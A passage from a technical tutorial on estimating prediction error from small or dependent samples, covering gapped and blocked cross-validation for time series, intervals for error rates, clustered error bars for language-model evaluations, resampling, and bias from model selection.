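With 100 points in five contiguous folds, the middle fold tests points 41 to 60. Gaps of 27 points on each side remove points 14 to 40 and 61 to 87, which leaves 26 points for training. The same gaps leave 53 training points for the first and last folds and 33 for the second and fourth. The gaps almost eliminate the bias from correlation between training and test points, but each model is now trained on only about a quarter to a half of the data.

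The calculation can be made less strict, because it treats every test point as if it were at the edge of the fold, while points in the middle are further from the training data. Li's bound also applies to the average over a fold, in which each test point's contribution depends on its own distances from the training data. For a middle fold of 20 points and the same β(d), the average leakage is at most about 0.44 × e^(−h/5). A gap of 19 keeps this average below 0.01 and leaves 42 training points for the middle fold.

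Forward validation needs only one gap, between the training and test data. Its leakage is at most Mβ(h), and a gap of 24 points is enough even for the first test point. Testing on the last 20 of 100 points then leaves the first 56 for training.

The bound requires the loss to have an upper limit. Squared error has none if the noise is Gaussian, so the evaluator has to cap it or use a bounded score instead, such as whether the forecast got the direction right.

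It also compares the score with the error on an *independent* case, whereas a forecaster usually predicts the values that come right after the training data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh consider this the more realistic target. They prove that the expected errors in the two settings differ by at most bs + Mβ(b), where b is any number of points hypothetically removed from the end of the training data. If s = 1/100 and β(d) = e^(−d/5), the bound is smallest at b = 15, and the difference is at most 0.20. A small leakage bound therefore doesn't guarantee an equally accurate estimate for the next few steps.

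### Where the mixing coefficient comes from

According to Lunde and Shalizi (2017), in *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series*, the mixing coefficients β(d) are typically unknown but can be estimated. Estimating them from 100 points is close to hopeless, because the definition covers every event that involves the whole past and the whole future, and a short record contains very few pairs of distant stretches to compare.

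Autocorrelation isn't a general substitute. Daily returns in a market where calm and turbulent periods alternate can have none, although their size is predictable.

A model of the series can provide a bound on β(d). Li shows that β(d) is at most the square root of half the mutual information between the past and the future, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For a Gaussian first-order autoregression, this bound is about φ^d/2. With φ = 0.8, the leakage bound is then about 0.8^h, which falls below 0.01 at a gap of 21 steps. The rule of thumb based on decay time gave a gap of 9 to 13 steps for the same series, and the bound at 13 steps is 0.055.

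I would trust the longer gap only as much as the model used to calculate it, because an error in φ changes the required gap substantially. If φ is actually 0.9, the same calculation gives 44.

People who use gaps often assume fast mixing without measuring it. *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places buffers between training and validation blocks of one 468-month economic series, and its theory assumes that β(d) falls at least geometrically.

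### The same device for prediction intervals

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a single forecast, with a width based on the model's errors on separate calibration data. If the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, a 90% interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) shows that under mixing, this guarantee still holds, but the promised coverage is lower by a few explicit terms that account for the limited calibration data and for the dependence between the training data and the test point. The paper concludes that the loss is mild for stationary series with weak dependence, but the theory offers limited protection if the distribution changes.

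When the record is short, the bound on even the mild loss of coverage can be large. One term in Koukorinis and Silva's bound is the smallest value of j/n + 2β(j) over all gaps j. If β(j) = e^(−j/5), this term is 0.23 for 100 observations and 0.035 for 1,000. With 100 observations, the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 90% interval therefore falls to about 67%, before subtracting the bound's other terms. Koukorinis and Silva acknowledge that the mixing bound overestimates the loss of coverage in practice.

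### Stability bounds for mixing data

The leakage bound applies to the expected score. A guarantee for one dataset must also limit how far the score can differ from its expected value. Mohri and Rostamizadeh combine stability with mixing to obtain this limit. They imagine removing b neighbours around a point, which changes a stable learner's predictions only slightly, and then treat the remaining blocks as independent.

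Their main result uses a stricter coefficient than β(d). It takes the worst case over past events, where β(d) takes an average. They call it φ(d), but since φ already means something else here, call it u(d). For a stationary series and a learner with uniform stability s, the difference between true and training error exceeds

ε + (6b + 1)s + 6Mu(b)

with probability at most 2 × exp(−2ε² / (nF²D²)), where

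F = 1 + 2 Σ u(i) and D = 2(b + 1)s + 2Mu(b) + M/n.

A larger b reduces the remaining dependence u(b) but multiplies the effect of instability, so the analyst has to choose b to balance the two. F grows with the memory of the series. If u and b are both zero, the result is the bound for independent data.

Suppose s = 1/n, M = 1 and u(d) = e^(−d/5). With 50 observations and the best choice of b, the bound is about 70, although the difference it bounds can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take roughly 750 million observations, compared with 1,680 for independent data. By the formula for an average, losses with autocorrelations of e^(−d/5) would cut the effective sample size only by a factor of about 10, so nearly all of the increase in required observations comes from the method of proof.

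The stricter coefficient also fails to decay for some common series. In a Gaussian autoregression, a sufficiently extreme value today makes an unusual value almost certain at any fixed distance d in the future, so u(d) is 1 for every d. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a second result that needs only β-mixing but adds a term that depends on the mixing coefficient.

Both results concern the training error, not the cross-validation score. They show that stable learners can generalise from dependent data, but an evaluator with a short record can't get a useful number from them.

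### Cross-validation on one long series

Lunde and Shalizi show that, for a single stationary series, the K-fold cross-validation estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true error as the series grows. They also show that the difference between the estimate and the true error is asymptotically Gaussian, so its distribution is close to a bell curve when the series is long enough.

The difficulty is that all the folds come from one realisation of the series. Lunde and Shalizi prove that, under suitable mixing, summaries of different parts of a long series become independent. This is plausible because the parts, like contiguous folds, depend strongly on each other only near their boundaries.

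They developed this argument for a different method, the bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by resampling the original one. Their version draws blocks of consecutive data to build a training set and a test set, fits the model on the training set, and scores it on both. It repeats this many times, recording how much the test error exceeds the training error each time. Adding a high percentile of these differences to the training error on the original data gives an upper limit for the true error.

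The bootstrap theorem assumes that β(d) falls slightly faster than 1/d³ and that the series is bounded. It also assumes that the loss and the fitted parameters respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Autoregressions fitted by least squares meet these smoothness conditions even if the real process is not an autoregression. A decision tree does not obviously meet them, because its structure can change when one case crosses a threshold.

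Lunde and Shalizi report that in simulations the bootstrap limits soon came close to their nominal coverage, even with a badly wrong model. That is encouraging for moderate samples, but neither theorem gives a minimum series length. The cross-validation result offers no assurance for 20 winters of hindcasts.

### The dispute over autoregressive models

Some researchers defend ordinary K-fold cross-validation, without blocks or gaps, for time series when the model is autoregressive. The evaluator puts each value and its predecessors in one row of a table, then randomly assigns the rows to folds.

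Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo argued in 2018 that ordinary K-fold cross-validation is valid for autoregressive models if the model's errors are uncorrelated. Neighbouring rows share a lot of data, but the model already receives the preceding values as inputs. If it uses them well, its errors are only noise, and the noise at one step doesn't help predict the noise at another.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, accepts that this view has become conventional wisdom and argues that it is wrong for finite samples. He traces it to a 1992 paper by Burman and Nolan. In his account, both groups start from the formula

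expected cross-validation error = noise variance + average squared distance of the held-out predictions from the true conditional means,

which Bergmeir and colleagues treat as an approximation. They then show that unpredictable errors do not add to the variance of the predictions through correlation.

Lusompa objects that the formula omits a term equal to minus twice the average covariance between each held-out prediction and the noise in the value it predicts. The same term made leave-one-out favour the two-neighbour average earlier.

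The covariance arises because the training rows include later data. Suppose y(t) = ρ × y(t − 1) + noise. An unusually large noise term at time t also raises y(t + 1), y(t + 2) and so on. When the evaluator leaves out the row for time t, those later values remain in the training set and influence the estimate of ρ. The held-out prediction therefore depends on the noise at time t, when it should be independent of it.

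Three rows are enough to produce the bias. In an example where the series starts at 1, ρ = 0.5 and each noise term is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the covariance averaged over all outcomes is −0.007 for the first row, −0.229 for the second and zero for the third. With a noise variance of 1, leave-one-out therefore overstates the expected squared error by about 0.16. This happens even though the errors are independent, which is a stronger condition than the defence of K-fold requires.

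The third row has no covariance because all its training data come earlier. Lusompa points out that this is true of the last observation in any such series, and the reasoning extends to every forward scheme. The bias also disappears in three other situations:

- The rows are independent, and the noise has mean zero given the inputs.
- The noise has mean zero given all the inputs, past and future, and is also unpredictable from earlier noise. Lusompa calls the first of these conditions unrealistic for most time series. An autoregression violates it, since each noise term becomes part of later inputs.
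- The series becomes infinitely long, so that a single noise term no longer affects the fitted coefficients.

Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure its size. For the first-order autoregression, an expansion for long series suggests that the bias is tiny. The 1/n term averages to zero, so the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². By comparison, a mean squared error from 50 independent Gaussian errors has a relative standard error of 20%.

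Bergmeir and colleagues' advice therefore seems sound in practice for judging a single autoregression with enough lags, even though the guarantee is only approximate. Comparing models is riskier because, as Lusompa notes, the bias can differ between candidates and change their ranking, and two good candidates may differ by very little.

Li considers the success of K-fold here consistent with his leakage bound, because the bound covers even the learner that exploits the leak most, and an autoregression with uncorrelated errors barely exploits it.

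A more serious danger is that the errors are correlated, which happens if the model has too few lags or the labels overlap. An evaluator can check the residuals for autocorrelation, but with 50 residuals the usual 95% band is about ±0.28, so a correlation of 0.2 would often go unnoticed.

### Which assumptions an evaluator can check

Several of the guarantees hold for any sample size, but the evaluator can seldom confirm all of their assumptions from a small sample.

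| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can a small sample confirm them? | Finite-sample or asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-k-out is unbiased for the error at size n − k | Independent cases from one distribution; a learner that ignores order | No, but knowing how people collected the data helps | Finite-sample |
| Leave-one-out is close to the true error (Devroye and Wagner) | The same, plus hypothesis stability | Rarely; theory covers a few learners, such as nearest-neighbour rules | Finite-sample, but empty at n = 50 with stability 1/n |
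| Leave-one-out is not much worse than the training error (Kearns and Ron) | Independent cases, error stability, a limited set of rules, and an estimate that rarely falls far below the training error | Partly; the type of learner settles some of them | Finite-sample |
| Training error is close to the true error (Bousquet and Elisseeff) | Independent cases, bounded loss, uniform stability | The stability, yes, for some penalised learners; independence, no | Finite-sample, but nearly empty at n = 50 with stability 1/n |
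| Leakage is at most 2Mβ(h) | Bounded loss and a known β(h) | No; β(h) has to come from a model or outside knowledge | Finite-sample |
| Training error is close to the true error for mixing data (Mohri and Rostamizadeh) | Stationarity, mixing, bounded loss, uniform stability | Only the stability, for some learners | Finite-sample, but empty for short records |
| K-fold is consistent and Gaussian for one series (Lunde and Shalizi) | Stationarity, sufficiently fast mixing, smooth loss and estimator | Smoothness, yes, from the form of the model; the others, no | Asymptotic |
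| Ordinary K-fold works for autoregressions (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo) | Uncorrelated errors, which requires enough lags | Partly; residuals reveal only strong autocorrelation | Approximate in finite samples; Lusompa's bias vanishes asymptotically |

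## Putting an interval on an estimate from few observations

A confidence interval is a range that should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The method's coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain it. The right method depends on where the scores come from. If the evaluator fits a model once and tests it on fresh cases, the scores can be independent, and simple methods work even for small samples. Cross-validation scores depend on one another because the models share training data, and no method for them is fully satisfactory.

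### A fixed model on fresh cases

Suppose a fixed model makes x errors on n independent cases, so its observed error rate is p = x/n. Most people use the normal approximation, which gives the interval p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When n is small and p is near 0 or 1, this interval can extend below zero or above one. If the model makes no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero.

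Three other intervals avoid these faults:

- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more errors would. Its coverage is at least 95% for any n and any true rate.
- The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that the candidate itself implies. With z = 1.96, its limits are [x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).
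- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the error rate. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the distribution after the test is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

The table shows these intervals for 40 cases, with their exact coverage at two true error rates.

| Interval | 4 errors in 40 | 0 errors in 40 | Coverage, true rate 10% | Coverage, true rate 2% |
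|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7% to 19.3% | 0% to 0% | 91% | 55% |
| Wilson | 4.0% to 23.1% | 0% to 8.8% | 94% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.8% to 23.7% | 0% to 8.8% | 97% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.1% to 23.1% | 0.1% to 8.6% | 94% | 95% |

When the true error rate is 2%, the normal interval fails mainly because 45% of such tests contain no errors. Even with 100 cases, its coverage is only 87%.

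### Bounding the error rate after no failures

When a test finds no failures, the evaluator usually wants only an upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n. The limit is slightly lower than the 8.8% in the table because the table's two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end. An evaluator needs 299 cases without a failure to get the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%.

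Suppose the invented probe flags all 1,200 test turns correctly. If the turns were independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.25%. They are not, so the team should count the 40 conversations instead. None contains a wrong flag, which gives an upper limit of 7.2%.

The 7.2% limit is on the share of conversations with at least one wrong flag, but it also bounds the error rate per turn. The share of turns with a wrong flag is 0 in a conversation with no wrong flags and at most 1 in any other, so its average across conversations can't exceed the share of conversations with a wrong flag. This holds however strongly the turns depend on one another.

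Without further assumptions, no valid method can always give a smaller upper limit than this. The probe might get every turn wrong in some conversations and none wrong in the rest, in which case the error rate per turn would equal the share of conversations with a mistake. If it made only one mistake in each bad conversation, the limit per turn would be 7.2%/30, or 0.24%. A test without failures cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

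An outside estimate of the correlation between turns narrows the range, but the answer still depends on how the team uses it:

| Assumption | Upper limit on the error rate per turn |
|---|---|
| 1,200 independent turns | 0.25% |
| Correlation of 0.3, beta-binomial model | 1.1% |
| Correlation of 0.3, effective sample size of 124 used as n | 2.4% |
| 40 independent conversations, any dependence within them | 7.2% |

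The beta-binomial model draws each conversation's error rate from a beta distribution and treats the turns as independent given that rate. Its limit is less than half the one from the effective sample size, although both use the same correlation. An effective sample size describes the variance of an average, which doesn't determine the chance of seeing no failures.

The argument for 7.2% requires conversations of equal length, or an error rate that gives every conversation equal weight. Without either condition, the share of wrong turns can be much higher than the share of failed conversations. If 5% of conversations have 100 turns each and fail on every turn, while the rest have 10 turns and no errors, about 34% of all turns are wrong. The limit still holds if the four templates have different failure rates, provided it is applied to new conversations from the same templates in equal numbers.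 For a given average failure rate, a test without failures is most likely when all templates have the same rate, so unequal rates only make the limit more conservative.

For new templates, there are only four units, so the limit would be 53% even if the team had picked its templates at random. Counting conversations also becomes crude once failures appear, because one bad conversation among the 40 raises the one-sided limit to 11.3% whether it contains one wrong flag or thirty.

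### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends normal-approximation standard errors for language-model evaluations, with a correction when questions come in related groups, or clusters. The correction adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error. To calculate the term, multiply the two scores' deviations from the overall mean for every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, sum the products and divide by n², where n is the total number of questions. Positive correlation within clusters makes this term positive, which increases the standard error. For the probe's equal-length conversations, the result is almost the same as a standard error calculated from the spread of the 40 conversations' error rates.

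Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors on three real evaluations. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the unclustered one for RACE-H and 3.05 times for DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The design-effect formula then gives a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question.

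These evaluations have between 250 and 1,045 clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the normal approximation is unsafe for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The approximation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each accuracy, simulated 200 tests of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 tests in all. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they fell further short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size.

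A shortfall of 2.5 points is modest, but it is an average over all accuracies, and the table above shows that the normal interval does much worse when failures are rare. The comparison also favours the Bayesian interval, because its uniform prior matches how Bowyer and colleagues generated the accuracies. When they generated the accuracies differently, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

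Clustered standard errors didn't solve the problem in their simulations of small tests. If every score is the same, the clustered standard error is zero too. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. The procedure is short:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of values from the prior, each containing an overall accuracy and a number that controls how much clusters differ.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of correct answers in every cluster, using the beta-binomial distribution.
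3. Resample the accuracies in proportion to these weights and read off the percentiles.

Their model gives a 95% upper limit of about 4% for the probe's 40 conversations, none of which had a wrong flag. This limit depends heavily on the prior for how much conversations differ, because the data can't correct that prior. I would report the 4% limit alongside the 7.2% one.

Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller's argument for the normal approximation assumes a large number of questions, and the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues show how the approximation performs with few. Many people will use whatever method their software implements. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements Miller's clustered standard errors and is not presented as offering any new statistical method.

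When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each question, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the estimated difference has half the variance it would have if the scores were treated as independent. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the paper's formula gives a half. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small tests, normal intervals for paired differences also contained the true difference much less often than their stated confidence level.

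### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap can also put an interval on a score. The evaluator draws cases with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average of many scores, but it is convenient for measures whose standard error has no simple formula.

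A bootstrap that draws single cases ignores clustering, so a cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used one to study how well language models find mistakes in solutions to 79 physics questions, with three solutions per question. They drew 79 questions with replacement, kept all three solutions to each, and recalculated every statistic. They repeated this 2,000 times. They did not resample the eight models that checked the solutions, because they had chosen those models rather than sampling them from a wider population.

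With very few clusters, the method gives intervals that are too narrow. If there are two clusters, A and B, a resample contains A twice a quarter of the time, B twice a quarter of the time, and one of each otherwise. The 95% interval therefore runs from A's score to B's score. If a cluster's score is equally likely to be above or below the true average, the two scores lie on opposite sides of it only half the time, so the interval's coverage is 50%. With T clusters, the coverage can't exceed 1 − 2^(1−T), which is 87.5% for four.

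Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this using existing results from different AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems from 12 code repositories. Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time from these results. A repository bootstrap had 91% coverage when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. The interval has no width with one repository because there is nothing to resample. Ignoring the repositories still gave 83% coverage in the one-repository case, because tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated.

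The correlation was much stronger in GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics question from a template. Qiu kept the test at 100 problems and reduced the number of templates:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
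| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The score became more than three times as variable, but the intervals that treated problems as independent stayed almost the same width. Qiu also divided the ten templates among three difficulty levels, leaving fewer than ten for each level.

For an average over few clusters, Student's t distribution gives a better interval than the bootstrap if the cluster scores are roughly normal. Suppose the probe's error rates on the four templates are 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%. The bootstrap interval for their average runs from 5.0% to 16.5%. The t interval, which multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96, runs from −1.3% to 21.3%. The impossible lower limit suggests that the normal assumption is doubtful here.

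To correct for this, Qiu estimated the correlation from a pilot on 15 separate questions, which gave 0.74. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, so Qiu widened the ordinary interval by its square root, a factor of 2.77. This raised coverage on the concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%. But when the score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. Qiu suspects that the pilot was too small to estimate the correlation for that score, but could not rule out other causes.

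The team with the probe could also borrow a correlation if it had results from an earlier set of conversations. But this only helps if the earlier data resemble the current data, and an earlier set with only four templates would give little information about how new templates vary.

### Resampling blocks of a time series

For a time series, the evaluator can resample blocks of consecutive losses. With 200 losses and blocks of 20, each resample joins ten blocks drawn with replacement. This preserves the dependence within each block but loses the dependence across block edges, which makes the interval too narrow. Longer blocks lose less of the dependence, but there are fewer of them to draw from.

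Suppose the losses follow the earlier autoregression with φ = 0.8 and the bootstrap uses non-overlapping blocks. The table gives the standard error implied by the expected bootstrap variance, as a share of the true standard error.

| Losses | Block length | Number of blocks | Bootstrap standard error / true standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 84% |
| 200 | 40 | 5 | 84% |
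| 20 | 5 | 4 | 52% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 52% |

With 200 losses, the bootstrap interval is somewhat too narrow. With 20, it is about half as wide as it should be at either block length, and a normal interval of that width covers the true value about 69% of the time instead of 95%. Actual coverage is lower, because an estimate from two or four blocks also varies greatly between datasets. For such a short series, a standard error based on a plausible range of φ is probably more useful than any resampling.

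### Repeated runs are not new cases

People often train a model several times with different random seeds and report the spread of the scores as an error bar. All the runs use the same test cases, so this spread shows how much the score depends on the seed but not how much it depends on the test cases. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, 2026) trained models to locate a smartphone in a mine from distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. They tested 299 repeated trainings on data collected 34 months later and reported a cautious score, the 5% quantile of precision over these trainings, of 0.39. This score varied by about ±0.08 with the mix of locations in the test, several times the spread between repeated trainings.

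Asking a language model the same question many times has a similar limit. In Miller's example, each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

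### Why cross-validation scores move together

Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles also reuses the same cases, and even a single run reuses them for training. With 100 cases in five folds, any two models share 60 of their 80 training cases. If those shared cases happen to be unrepresentative, both models do worse than usual and the error scores in both folds go up. Scores within a fold are also related because they come from the same model.

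The simplest interval uses a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the n held-out losses divided by √n, as if the losses were independent. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals computed this way should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, analysed the variance of the cross-validation score. For independent cases in random folds of m cases each, it depends on only three numbers. Let v be the variance of a single held-out loss, w the covariance between two losses in the same fold, and c the covariance between two losses in different folds. Each loss shares a fold with m − 1 others, and n − m losses are in other folds, so

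variance of the score = v/n + w(m − 1)/n + c(n − m)/n.

Even tiny covariances can matter. In the simulation by Bates and colleagues, the simple method underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65. With 90 losses, an average correlation of just under 0.02 between them is enough to cause an underestimate that large.

### Why no unbiased variance estimate exists

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula applied to the losses from one run of K-fold cross-validation estimates the variance of the cross-validation score without bias for every distribution. This is because the covariance between folds can't be separated from the average loss.

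An unbiased estimate of a variance has to be built from products of pairs of losses, including each loss times itself. If μ is the expected loss, the expected product is v + μ² for a loss times itself, w + μ² for two losses in the same fold, and c + μ² for two losses in different folds.

Any weighted sum of these products therefore has the expected value

A(v + μ²) + B(w + μ²) + C(c + μ²),

where A, B and C are the total weights on the three kinds of product. To equal the variance above for all values of v, w and c, the weights must be A = 1/n, B = (m − 1)/n and C = (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, so the sum also contains μ². Removing μ² would require the weights to add up to 0, and they can't do both.

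If c were known to be zero, products of losses from different folds would estimate μ² alone, and the evaluator could subtract it. But the evaluator can't tell from one cross-validation run whether the average loss is high or the shared training sample made all the models unusually bad. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that make extra assumptions or fit more models.

### Correcting with an assumed correlation

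Nadeau and Bengio proposed a widely used correction in 2003. It applies to J repeated random splits, each with the same number of training and test cases. They assume that the average losses from any two splits have a correlation ρ equal to the share of the data in the test set. The usual variance of the J averages, S², has the expected value σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of one of them. The variance of their overall mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the corrected estimate

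S² × (1/J + test cases/training cases).

Without the last term, this would be the ordinary S²/J. For ten splits, each with a tenth of the data used for testing, the correction raises the variance from 0.10S² to 0.21S² and widens the interval by a factor of 1.45. People often also apply the correction to K-fold cross-validation.

The true correlation depends on the learner and the data, so a fixed value can be too high or too low. Bates and colleagues object that corrections of this kind don't address the covariance that causes the problem. A rough correction is still much better than none. In their simulation with 90 cases, the simple interval needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, and widening it by a factor of 1.45 would have cut its miss rate from 31% to roughly 14%, if the errors were normal.

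### Estimating the error of cross-validation with more cross-validation

Bates and colleagues instead compare cross-validation estimates with held-out data that played no part in them. They call this nested cross-validation, although the name more often refers to tuning a model within each training set. The steps are:

1. Divide the data at random into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds to get an error estimate.
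3. Fit a model to all K − 1 folds and calculate its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Record the squared difference between the two numbers. Also record the variance of the losses in the fold set aside, divided by the number of cases in it.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions.
6. Subtract the average of the recorded variances from the average of the squared differences.

The fold set aside is small, so its average loss is noisy, and part of the squared difference comes from this noise rather than from error in the cross-validation estimate. The subtraction corrects for this and leaves an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation on a dataset with one fold fewer. Bates and colleagues scale this estimate by (K − 1)/K to allow for the full dataset, and use its square root as the standard error. They also correct the centre of the interval for the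 smaller training sets.

The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the error of the fitted model in their simulations, so the target is 10%.

| Model and data | Simple interval missed | Nested interval missed | Nested width / simple width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 cases, 20 features, lowest possible error 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| The same, lowest possible error 23% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
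| Sparse logistic regression, 90 cases, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| The same, 200 cases | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse linear regression, 50 cases, 500 features | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| The same, 100 cases | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

The nested intervals are clearly better, though still slightly too narrow for the smallest datasets. Testing once on a fifth of the data and then refitting on all of it gave intervals more than twice as wide as the simple ones, but these wider intervals still missed the true value 16% of the time with 90 cases and 22% with 50.

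Followed literally, the method requires 20,000 model fits with the ten folds and 200 random divisions used in these simulations. That is feasible for a probe on stored activations but not for a large neural network.

It also assumes independent cases. For clustered data, the natural adaptation is to put whole conversations in each fold and treat each conversation's error rate as one loss. With the probe's 40 conversations in five folds, each variance in step 4 would rest on eight error rates, and there would be fewer independent units than in any row of the table. A single autocorrelated series doesn't meet the assumption. If the series is short, it is probably better to fit the model once, test it on later data and accept a wide interval based on the effective sample size of the losses.

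## Tuning and choosing models on the same few data

An interval around a score assumes that the evaluator chose the model before seeing the score. People often try several versions, keep the best one and report the score that made them choose it. That score is too good on average, because the choice favours versions that scored well partly by chance on the test data.

### The best of many scores

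Suppose someone tests 50 classifiers on 100 cases, half of them positive, and each classifier guesses at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its measured accuracy has a standard error (SE) of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 50 will score about 61%.

A simple approximation for the expected lead of the best score over the truth, when all N candidates are equally good, is

SE × √(2 ln N).

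For N = 50 this gives 2.8 standard errors, or an accuracy of 64%. The formula overestimates because it is an upper limit. Let M be the largest of the N errors in the scores. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all the candidates, and with Gaussian errors each term has expected value e^(t²SE²/2). Taking expected values and logarithms shows that the expected value of M is at most (ln N)/t + t × SE²/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/SE, where it equals the formula, SE × √(2 ln N).

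The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. For independent Gaussian scores, it is 1.5 standard errors with 10 candidates, 2.2 with 50 and 3.2 with 1,000. Cutting the effective sample size to a quarter doubles the bias, about the same increase as going from 10 candidates to 1,000.

Candidates that make similar mistakes produce less bias. If the scores of the 50 classifiers had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the best classifier's expected score would be 55%. For the invented probe, suppose the team tries 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 10%, and their scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. With the standard error of 2.7 points calculated earlier, the expected value of the lowest measured error rate is about 6.4%.

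In practice, candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and the noise in the scores are both Gaussian and vary equally across candidates, about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate reflects better quality. Choosing the winner can therefore be sensible even though its score is inflated.

For this reason, Tippett recommends using one dataset to fit the models, a second to choose between them and a third to estimate the skill of the chosen model. The climate forecasting tool described earlier, which leaves out three years at a time, doesn't follow this rule. It picks the number of spatial patterns with the best cross-validated skill and reports that same skill as the forecast skill.

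### Steps taken before the split

Choices made before cross-validation starts can do more damage, because they are easy to overlook. Tippett describes a real case in which forecasters started with 40 runs of a climate model. They kept the runs whose skill exceeded a threshold, reduced these to a few patterns and kept the skilful patterns as predictors. They cross-validated only after these steps and got a correlation of 0.84. Tippett applied the same procedure to random numbers 1,000 times and got an average correlation of 0.8.

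The cross-validation correctly refitted the final regression without each held-out year, but that year had already been used to choose the predictors. With 20 independent years and 1,000 unrelated predictors, the strongest correlation with the target is typically about 0.7, and leaving one year out of the final regression hardly changes it. The remedy is to repeat the screening from scratch within each training set.

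The effect isn't always so large. Another of Tippett's examples predicted rainfall across the Philippines, using a statistical criterion to choose between the long-term average and a regression on El Niño conditions at each location. Repeating this choice inside the cross-validation changed the selected model in some places, and the places where forecasts had little skill were the most affected.

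Normalisation can also leak information about the test data. If an evaluator subtracts the four-year average rainfall from the data and then tests a model that always predicts zero, the score is the training error of 5 instead of the held-out error of 8.9. With 20 independent years, the two errors would differ by only about 10%, so this leak matters mostly in small samples, as long as the mean doesn't change. Scaling the inputs usually leaks less than adjusting the outcomes, because it gives no direct information about the outcomes.

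### Bias correction in El Niño hindcasts

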